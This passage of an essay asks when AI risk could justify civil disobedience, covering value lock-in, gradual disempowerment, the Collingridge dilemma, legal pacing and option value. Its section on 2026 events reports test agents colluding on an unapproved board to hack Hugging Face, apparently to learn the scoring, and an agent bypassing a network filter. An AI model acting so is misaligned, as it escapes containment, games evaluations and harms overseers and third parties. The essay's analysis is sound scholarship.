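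Their answer starts with how a regime could preserve its ruler's values. Later readers of laws and scriptures have to guess what the writers would have wanted in cases they never imagined. An AI system trained on the ruler's values could answer such questions directly, and its owners could store exact copies in so many places that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could destroy them all. The system's values might still shift as it learned. To prevent this, the regime could restart an untouched copy of the original for each important decision, or ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. The regime would also have to defend itself. If it already had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could run enough surveillance to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

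*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a case in which a dominant country, company or alliance trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and puts it in charge of all military and police machines. The dominant power then brings back the AGI's original version from time to time to check that later versions still follow the constitution. The essay compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, in place of the Supreme Court.

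All this would clearly take away later choice, but Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lasting institutions would be *feasible*, and say that they discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to build them. They are confident that values could be stored and a dominant regime defended. They are less confident that an AI system's values could be kept fixed, because that would require solving the still unsolved problem of giving it the intended values. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that abolishing old age would have kept the average dictator in power for only about four more years. The case for lock-in therefore depends heavily on dominance and obedient machines, not on immortality alone.

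In a later essay, Forethought questions the word "lock-in" because it suggests a condition that nobody can leave, whereas in some of the most important cases the people in power could change course but never do. This makes little difference for a theory of democracy, because self-correction requires that *citizens* can change things, and a ruler who might relent but never does has taken that ability away from them. The essay also describes a possibility that is in some ways more disturbing. Rulers who could design the minds of later generations would not need to spy on or imprison them, and could even let everyone vote, because the new citizens would sincerely approve of the regime.

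Some kinds of lock-in would protect later choice. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to have an institution that resists every change except those that come from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. Forethought's collection *Better Futures* recommends explicitly temporary commitments as a way to keep options open. But a rule can foreclose later choice even if it is adopted democratically, as it would if ninety per cent of a population voted to have machines enforce one religion for ever.

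### Disempowerment without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose self-government without an AI rebellion or a human plot. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. People earn money because somebody needs their work, and companies make what those people want to buy. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Governments likewise need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have reason to educate and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do even more to keep economies and states serving people than visible controls such as votes and consumer boycotts.

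If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, the dependence would fade. Companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to companies that did not, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Unrest would also threaten it less, since AI surveillance might let it predict and prevent unrest, and AI police would never refuse an order. Elections could continue while this happened. In the milder version, people remain rich but have little say. In the extreme version, they cannot compete with machines for land and energy and may be unable to feed themselves.

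Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters could make matters worse by using the state to protect themselves. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government more than it depended on them. Meanwhile, companies would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion.

The evidence for the mechanism comes largely from "rentier states", which fund themselves from oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its permanence. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, as the Shah's fall showed, and that no past state has done without them. That is fair, but it also means that past cases can't be used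 to confirm the claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for also assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. People who lose their jobs might interrupt it. Sterri and Skjelbred think that rapid automation could unite labour movements across borders behind a ban on advanced AI research. But they expect a slow transition to have the opposite effect, because governments could buy off discontent with small concessions and workers would blame themselves for failing to retrain. If they are right, people are less likely to resist a gradual loss of influence than a rapid one.

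Gradual disempowerment is a difficult case for defenders of civil disobedience because the harm would start as correctable and become foreclosing. In the early stages, voters can still tax, regulate or forbid AI, so critics can reasonably tell protesters to campaign for those measures. In the late stages, voters could no longer reverse the harm, but the state could ignore a sit-in as easily as an election. Defenders who appeal to irreversibility therefore need to argue that, between these stages, voters will probably fail to act while they still can.

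### Job losses, released models and data centres

Most disputes about AI concern more immediate harms than these, such as job losses. Job losses are usually costly but correctable, since a government can tax the companies that gain, pay for retraining or restrict automation. A translator of 58 who never works again may well have suffered an irreversible loss, but he keeps his vote and can use it against the people he holds responsible. A protester can still cite job losses as a step towards gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces such a path, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford to live. A government could intervene at many points along this path, for instance by supporting incomes or controlling how employers bring AI into workplaces, so a protester who relies on it has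 to explain why governments would fail at all of them.

The public release of a model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it, is irreversible. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, no law can reliably recall every copy. But a release takes away later choice only if the model could cause or help cause one of the outcomes above, and democracies have so far survived many releases. A release may even make a seizure of power less likely, because it prevents one company or government from keeping the technology to itself.

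Building a data centre is mostly reversible, even if it looks permanent. A government can cut off the electricity, and the owner can sell the building or fill it with other computers. The money and emissions can't be recovered, and a town may never get its meadow back, but its residents can still vote against the next data centre. A data centre threatens later choice only because someone might train or run a dangerous system there, so a protester who blocks a construction site to protect later choice has to argue that the system would take it away.

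As with the German missiles, a decision about AI is often easier to reverse than its consequences. Training a model is a long computation, and if the company stops it halfway, the partly trained model is just a file stored on a disk. But once people run a system, its effects can be impossible to undo.

### What happened in 2026

Both sides can cite events from the summer and autumn of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how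 the test was scored.

In this scheme the breach was harmful but correctable. It matters more for what it suggests about control, because the measures meant to keep the agents apart and contained failed to do either. Disclosure matters too, because democracies cannot correct failures they don't know about. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions two other incidents that became public only later, one involving RubyGems in May and one at an Australian government health portal in June. It warns that European reporting rules could leave similar cases unreported.

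In 2026, however, OpenAI paused training twice and reportedly dropped a planned release. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised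 limits in internal tests.

A leading company halted expensive work several times in two months, and nothing prevented it. This is good evidence that development has not yet become unstoppable. It is also some evidence that warnings can arrive in time. Sterri and Skjelbred write that a useful warning would have to be alarming enough to make people act but not do irreparable damage itself, and the Hugging Face breach seems to fit.

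The pauses are weaker evidence that a democracy can correct its mistakes, because OpenAI stopped itself. Voters had no part in that decision and will have none in the decision to resume. Each halt also came after something had gone wrong or a test had shown a fault. Halting at that point works well for correctable harms, but it would be no use against a harm that took away later choice if no tolerable warning came first.

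### Why sceptics expect time to correct mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025. They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely, but deny that greater capability has to bring greater power. They would rather stop AI from gaining power than rely on giving it the right goals. People who fear superintelligence tend to think safety depends on those goals, because they assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does. Engineers already have many ways to keep a system from gaining power. For example, they can give it access only to what it needs, add automatic cut-offs, monitor it for odd behaviour, and design its tools so that people can reverse its actions.

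They also expect events to move slowly. In slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the time people take to adopt the products and adapt to them. If dangerous uses spread at that pace, voters and regulators would see many small failures before any large one. The essay also predicts that recursive self-improvement will be gradual, with automation taking over AI research without a single moment at which it accelerates out of control.

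If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI is unlikely to take away later choice suddenly, and the second premise of the argument is much weaker. They made their view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion will be hard to settle, because they discount in advance experiments in which people give a small sum to charity, on the grounds that people often do so anyway, and no ethical experimenter can ask subjects to do anything seriously against their interests.

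Some critics reject the argument's premises. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough even without the right goals. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong published a year after the essay, makes some of the same points with different evidence. The Hugging Face breach gives the critics some support on the speed of adoption and on control. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the agents were still in testing and could do harm before any customer adopted them. The isolation that failed was a control of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could reasonably reply that the isolation was badly built and should be improved, and that breaking into one company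 is far less serious than taking over a country.

Their case is weaker against the other mechanisms. The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which a group trying to seize power would probably want most. It recognises concentrated power as a serious danger and recommends decentralisation in response. Gradual disempowerment needs no sudden jump in capability, so slow adoption does not rule it out. Against this mechanism, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a different prediction, that more and more human jobs will consist of supervising AI, mainly because badly controlled AI is bad for business.

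Kulveit and colleagues expect the reverse, that businesses which keep close human supervision will lose to those which give it up. The essay's best evidence is the history of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results and failed. But Cruise fell behind partly because regulators took away its licence, so the example supports relying on supervision backed by an effective state more than it supports relying on market competition. Crashes are also visible and expensive for the company that causes them. No company loses money when citizens lose a little of their influence over the government, so competition gives companies no particular reason to prevent that loss.

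Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were responding to a critic who shared their view of AI's economic effects so far but thought its dangers justified measures such as restricting what companies may release. They describe the disadvantages of such measures and prefer to make society better able to withstand misuse and recover from it. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in this resilience. Their advice therefore also depends on governments acting before serious harm occurs.

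### When a claim of irreversibility is too loose

Campaigners against AI sometimes call a decision irreversible when they mean that its outcome would be. Permission for a training run, for example, can be withdrawn, but an irreversible consequence might come first. A careful speaker would name that consequence and explain how it would happen.

It is also a bad sign when the evidence and the protest concern different harms. Someone who cites the danger of extinction and then blocks an office that sells invoice-sorting software has not shown that the software could contribute to extinction. Other claims treat a possibility as a forecast. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could make itself last for millions of years, not that one will. A speaker who cites them should explain why anyone would build such a regime and how that person would first become dominant.

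The claim that "AI will permanently destroy democracy" leaves out who would rule afterwards. If the rulers are human, a listener can ask why a strike, a mutiny, a foreign army or a quarrel among them would not bring them down. If they are machines, the listener can ask why nobody could switch them off. There may be good answers, and the mechanisms above are attempts at them, but a speaker who has none is probably describing a serious harm that people could still undo.

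Claims about a point of no return need the same care. Stop AI places that point where a system outdoes the best human experts at inventing new AI. A system might reach it while its developers still controlled the computers it ran on, and they could then refuse to let it build a successor. That moment would be very dangerous and perhaps the last good chance to stop, but people would still have the choice.

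## Can law act in time? The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The third premise of the argument from irreversibility is that lawful means may not work before a foreclosing outcome arrives or becomes unavoidable. A legislature may still be debating whether to stop a dangerous technology when it becomes too late to do so. The general slowness of legislatures doesn't establish this premise, because most technologies also take a long time to do serious damage, and people can usually repair some of it. A defender of the argument has to show that law would be too slow for this particular danger.

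### Why governments regulate too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known explanation of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they do know, the technology is entrenched and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

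More diligent research would not remove the ignorance because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only once companies have turned it into products, deployed them on a large scale and made them part of social and economic life. That same process makes any harm difficult to undo. Nobody could have learned what mass car ownership does to a city by studying the first few hundred cars, and once millions of people had bought houses they could reach only by car, the knowledge was much harder to act on.

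One of Collingridge's own cases was energy planning. Planners who fear blackouts forecast demand generously and have large power stations built to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more electricity, so the forecast seems to have been right and the planners build again. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Since the planners count only a shortage as a mistake, another large power station always looks safer to them than insulation or smaller local generators. The system becomes hard to change without anyone intending it, through decisions that each look prudent at the time.

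Something similar may be happening with AI. A company that fears falling behind builds computing capacity for the models it expects to need, and then has a reason to train models large enough to use that capacity. A government that fears a rival country can reason the same way.

But the argument from irreversibility requires that control become impossible, and Collingridge claimed only that it becomes slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling mention his example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The mistake took decades to correct, and lead harmed many people in the meantime, but countries eventually removed lead from petrol. The dilemma explains why people tend to act late. To show that acting late would mean losing control for good, a defender of the argument still needs one of the mechanisms by which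 AI might take away later choice.

### Technologies that are cheap to correct

Collingridge advised societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could undo. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He drew on Karl Popper, who held that people cannot avoid error and should arrange things so that they can find and remove it. Popper had applied this idea to governments, and Collingridge extended it to technology.

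Collingridge defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. He called a technology insensitive to error if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and if the mistake leaves them little worse off than the right choice would have. When nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less by abandoning them. He also wanted several technologies in use at once, and many small units rather than a few very large ones. He thought people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps.

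Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. A large AI data centre shows all four, but the software that runs in it shows few of them. A company can withdraw a model from its own service in an afternoon, although it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. Collingridge's warning about competition probably fits AI better. He argued that when everyone believes a technology is the future, rivals race along the same path and stop looking for others.

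Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that correctability is expensive, because somebody has to pay for monitoring, for the errors that still occur, and for the time it takes to correct them. Genus and Stirling add that a society that prefers small, flexible units gives up economies of scale. They also see a tension between Collingridge's small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to require large and urgent ones. In his later work, Collingridge wanted decisions to come from "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto", but he never explained how to determine which groups a technology affects. If every group worried about AI had a veto, the result would look much like the Polish parliament that Zippelius warned about.

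These likely drawbacks may be worth accepting. If a mistake with AI could remove later choice altogether, avoiding it would justify a good deal of monitoring and lost efficiency. Protesters who rely on Collingridge should therefore ask for development in reversible steps, and for a halt where that is impossible.

### Why law falls behind

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. It concerns how quickly lawmakers can act on what they know, rather than what they can know, which is the subject of Collingridge's dilemma. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected the main arguments for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislation, regulation and the courts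 are, if anything, slowing down.

Marchant gives two explanations. First, lawmakers often write statutes as if circumstances will not change. When the United States Congress tightened its air pollution law in 1990, it tied penalties for the states to the existing ozone limit, even though the same law required the regulator to review that limit every five years. The regulator changed the limit in 1997, the penalties stopped making sense, and years of litigation followed. Second, the institutions have become slower. Legislatures have time for only a few subjects and usually take one up after a crisis, during a brief "window" that may not open again for decades. Regulators must do more and more analysis before a rule will survive in court.

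His best example of delay is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of such chemicals. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could do so, and Congress didn't act until 1996.

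A footnote in the same chapter describes a case closer to the fears about AI. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because they thought it might start a reaction that would destroy the earth. The court refused to delay the experiment, though its spokesperson admitted that a decision on the merits might take several years. By then, a ruling for the opponents would have come too late to prevent the disaster they feared. The case shows how poorly ordinary litigation suits a foreclosing outcome. It also shows why judges hesitate to halt a project because of a predicted catastrophe, since the accelerator has run for years without destroying the earth.

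The evidence for a *general* gap is weaker. Much of it consists of experts in various fields saying that law has failed to keep up, and figures for the growth of patents, journals and computing power. Twice as many patents doesn't mean that legislatures have twice as much to do. Marchant himself thought it was too soon to regulate nanotechnology in 2011, because nobody yet knew how it would develop or what its risks were, and he warned that early rules can lock in inferior designs.

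Marchant does not think slowing science down is realistic either, least of all for a technology with economic or military value. Allenby adds in *Governance and Technology Systems* that cultures that block a technology tend to end up dominated by those that embrace it. Marchant would rather make law faster. A legislature can write a sunset clause, under which a statute expires unless lawmakers renew it, so that neither side can rely on the status quo. It can also order periodic reviews. California did this in 1990, when it required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles from 1998. The reviews, held every two years, led to repeated delays and revisions. Regulators could adjust the rule to what engineers had achieved, but carmakers could never be sure what the rule would be, and they had a reason to behave strategically.

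### How law adapts anyway

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks it is misleading to describe law as losing a race with technology. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that people are subject to law whatever tools they use, so most inventions need no new law. Killing someone with a newly invented device is murder, and drivers of the latest car model still have to stop at a red light.

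Courts also adapt old law to new conduct, and a judge cannot refuse to decide a case because the technology is unfamiliar. In 1955, for example, an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex takes effect. A telex is instantaneous like a telephone call but written like a letter, and different rules applied to calls and letters. The court applied the telephone rule, which settled the law on telex without legislation. Bennett Moses admits that this process is slow and piecemeal.

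Bennett Moses's later article, *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), separates four complaints that people tend to conflate when they say that law has fallen behind: a need for special laws to ban, restrict or encourage a technology; uncertainty about how existing rules apply; rules that now cover too much or too little; and rules whose original justification has disappeared. She does not think clever drafting can prevent these problems, and looks to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to deal with them as they arise.

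The list is useful for judging an AI protest. Courts are good at resolving uncertainty, and they can stretch an old rule to fit a new case. But opponents of superintelligence want a special law that restricts or bans a technology, and courts hardly ever supply one. Courts also mostly act after someone has suffered a loss and sued. That works for a defective car, but after an AI outcome that forecloses future democratic choice, there might be no court to hear the case. Bennett Moses therefore answers the claim that AI exists in a legal vacuum well, but only partly answers the claim that a ban would come too late.

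Genus and Stirling report that other critics, Johnston and Kiran, read Collingridge as separating technology too sharply from society, as if a technology develops first and society responds afterwards. Funders, engineers and officials shape a technology from the beginning, so people can influence it at many points between the first experiment and the finished product. Collingridge answered that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side, and Genus and Stirling mostly defend him. But the criticism weakens the idea that control has to wait for a statute. Public bodies already decide whether a data centre gets its electricity and which AI systems an army buys. If these decisions can change the course of AI, citizens have lawful ways to act besides seeking a new law from a national legislature. However, the people who make these decisions usually have some other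 purpose in mind, such as local jobs or cheaper administration.

Law can also act too quickly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a rushed response to a new technology may be more dangerous than the technology itself, because lawmakers may give up law's durability and its equal application to everyone, politically favoured or not. This matters to anyone who fears that AI will help a few people seize power. An emergency law that let a president decide which companies may train powerful models would act quickly, but it might also give him the control over AI that it was meant to prevent anyone from having.

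### Urgency without certainty

The Collingridge dilemma gives protesters a reason for urgency. By the time everyone agrees that a technology is dangerous, it will probably be entrenched. It is therefore unreasonable to demand that opponents of AI first prove their forecast beyond doubt, since such proof might come only from the catastrophe.

The Collingridge dilemma also means that protesters cannot be certain. Early in the life of a technology nobody knows its effects well, including the people who fear it. A protester cannot use the dilemma to excuse weak evidence and then announce that AI will kill everyone. He can honestly claim only that the danger is serious enough to act on while it remains uncertain. This claim is respectable, but it is much weaker than some of what activists say, and it puts his case further from the clear and visible injustice that Rawls wanted.

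The dilemma also applies to every new technology, from railways and nanotechnology to household appliances. If it were enough to weaken the duty to wait, every invention would weaken citizens' duty to obey the law. If anything distinguishes AI, it is the evidence that AI could remove later choice and could do so soon.

### The timing test

How soon is too soon can be put as a subtraction:

*latest useful start = date at which choice would close − time lawful action needs*

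The closing date is the last day on which people could still prevent the outcome, which may be well before anyone suffers harm. The time lawful action needs runs until the law actually constrains somebody, so it includes drafting, debate, votes, the delay before the duties begin, any challenge in court and the time a regulator needs to hire staff. Critics can fairly tell protesters to campaign and vote as long as lawful action begun now could take effect by the closing date, but after that the advice is no longer enough.

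The test also creates a difficulty for protesters. Civil disobedience does not normally stop a technology by itself, since the police remove the blockade and the company resumes work. It succeeds by getting the public and lawmakers to act, which takes time. Suppose the public would lose the chance to choose in four years. If ordinary legislation takes seven years and an urgent law takes two, a protest that got lawmakers to pass an urgent law could make the difference. If the chance would be lost in six months, even an urgent law would come too late. Protesters would then have to justify stopping companies directly, which is much harder. The argument from timing therefore supports civil disobedience only when ordinary legislation would miss the deadline and an urgent law would meet it.

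Nobody knows the closing date, so in practice the test has to use probabilities. Someone might think there is a 2 per cent chance that choice will close within eighteen months and a 10 per cent chance within seven years. On those estimates, a law that takes seven years has a 10 per cent chance of arriving too late. That is a reason to hurry, even though the law would probably arrive in time.

### Eighteen months in Illinois

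The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a law on advanced AI, in July 2026. Its audits begin only in 2028, about eighteen months later. In most industries this delay would be normal, because companies need time to prepare and auditors need training.

The usual measure of how much AI might change in that interval is the "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the length of task that each system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Several later estimates put the horizon's doubling time at about four months, including those in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

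At that rate, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would double four and a half times in eighteen months, a roughly 23-fold increase. If a system could complete two-day tasks when the governor signed the law, its successor would be able to complete tasks of about nine working weeks by the time the audits began.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over eighteen months, the shorter figure produces about seventyfold growth and the longer one about sevenfold. All these calculations assume that the trend continues, which a sceptic would dispute.

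METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best systems have reached the upper end of the task set, and a test cannot distinguish well between systems that succeed at nearly all of its tasks. METR therefore reported the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, as "at least" sixteen hours. The same month, METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

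Task length does not measure danger, even if it is measured perfectly. A system that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as likely to escape control or help someone seize a government, because that also depends on what the system is trying to do, what its owners connect it to, how well they watch it, and whether it can succeed outside a controlled test. A half-hour task in a laboratory could be more dangerous than a month of bookkeeping. A system that completes only half of its tasks would also be too unreliable for a plot in which a single failure would alert everybody. The figure of 23 still means that auditors who start in 2028 may have to examine systems quite unlike those that legislators had in mind in 2026, which is the pacing problem in its ordinary form.

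### A fast forecast and a slow one

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that outdo the best human programmers early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. It presents 2027 as a plausible date, though some of its authors thought a later one more likely. If democratic choice were lost at the end of 2027, a law that needed eighteen months would have had to start by the end of June 2026, just before the governor signed SB 315. On this forecast, the Illinois audits would begin after that loss.

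The Forecasting Research Institute reported very different dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of specialists and of superforecasters, people with a good record of prediction. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the opportunity to choose ended in 2050, legislators could start work as late as 2043 even on a law that took seven years.

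So depending on the forecast, the same statute is either already too late or needed in about seventeen years. Averaging the two forecasts would not settle this, because they concern different achievements. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A median leaves out the chance of early arrival, which the test needs most because that chance makes a slow law dangerous. Someone who thinks AGI will most likely arrive around 2050 may still see a real chance of it before 2032.

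More importantly, neither group predicts when democratic choice would be lost. Each forecasts when AI will reach some level of ability, and an irreversible outcome could come years after that, or never. It could also come earlier, since a president might use systems well short of superintelligence to replace disobedient soldiers. *AI 2027* does describe what might happen next, but it has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which a slowdown keeps people in charge. A protester who cites either group's forecast to give a year for the end of democratic choice is therefore adding an inference of his own, which he should be able to explain.

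### The law in the autumn of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law, shows how long lawful action can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

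| Law | Starting point | When the duties begin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | About 6½ to 7¼ years |
| New York RAISE Act | Passage by the legislature, June 2025 | January 2027 | About 1½ years |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | Signature, July 2026 | 2028 | About 1½ years |

The intervals are not strictly comparable, since only the European one includes the legislative debate. The European delay also matters less than it seems for outcomes that would take away later choice, because "high-risk" in the Act mostly means uses such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw such a model from the European market. But such an order would not stop a company in California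 from running the model on its own computers, which is where the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). These measures are sensible and could give lawmakers the information they need, but they do not forbid anyone from building superintelligence.

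The United States had no comparable federal statute by early October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A day later, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). This supports Bennett Moses's argument, since the commission could open its investigation without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

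The United States and China also began to talk about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither limits AI development. But the most common reason for not stopping is the fear that the other country won't stop, so even a modest channel makes it harder to argue that there is no lawful international route.

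By October 2026 legislators had mostly chosen to require information, and no law about to take effect in America would halt the development of superintelligence. This does not show that lawful means have failed. A protester who wants a halt can say that the ordinary process would have to start almost from nothing. An opponent can reply that legislators have considered AI repeatedly and decided against a halt, so the protester has lost the argument rather than run out of time.

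### When governments and companies moved quickly

Some authorities have acted in much less than seven years. Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release, and let it return about a month later, once OpenAI had made changes. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its self-driving cars dragged a pedestrian. Both authorities used powers they already had. California's SB 53, a safety law for advanced AI, took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. But the debate over such a law had been going on since at least 2024, when he vetoed a stricter bill.

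These examples suggest that a legislature could do most to weaken the third premise by giving a regulator the power to suspend dangerous training runs before that power is needed. Lawful action would then take days instead of years. Protesters who are worried about timing have good reason to demand this, and it is a more modest demand than a permanent ban. It would not help if the regulator failed to notice the danger or was unwilling to act.

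Governments can also be quick to act against protesters. In his foreword to Marchant and colleagues' book, the philosopher Peter French recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing weaving machines in November 1811 and destroyed about 1,100 of them in three months. The government sided with the factory owners, made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent in the army. At least 24 Luddites were hanged. They were armed and destroyed property, so they were not practising civil disobedience, but their case shows that Parliament could act quickly when it was sure whose interests it wanted to protect. Law is slow partly because of its procedures and partly because of what lawmakers want, and protest can hope to change only the latter.

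Companies can act faster than any legislature, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026, but they can reverse their decisions just as fast. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it now reserves the right to continue development if it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

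## Weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of stopping

Even if the law would act too late to stop a dangerous AI system, stopping it sooner may not be justified, because a halt can also do harm. People may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a less careful developer may take the lead. A protester who wants a pause therefore has to show that its benefits would outweigh its harms, and that the protest has some real chance of bringing it about. Economists have a method for comparing these benefits and harms, which they developed for decisions about forests.

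### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the authority preserves the forest now, it can still allow logging next year, but it cannot undo the clearing. When nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, clearing it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is called the option value, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves it out. Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

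*Quasi-option value*, from the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, gives a numerical example of a similar choice. Keeping a forest for two periods is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then turning it into farmland is worth 140 in either case. An authority that waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, so it gets 320 in the first and 140 rather than 60 in the second.

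Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule, which in words is:

*option value = average result of choosing best in each case − result of the choice that is best on average*

The value of learning before deciding can never be negative, because someone who knows which case they are in can always do at least as well as someone who has to guess. But it is zero if nothing they learn would change their decision. As Fisher stresses, the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting.

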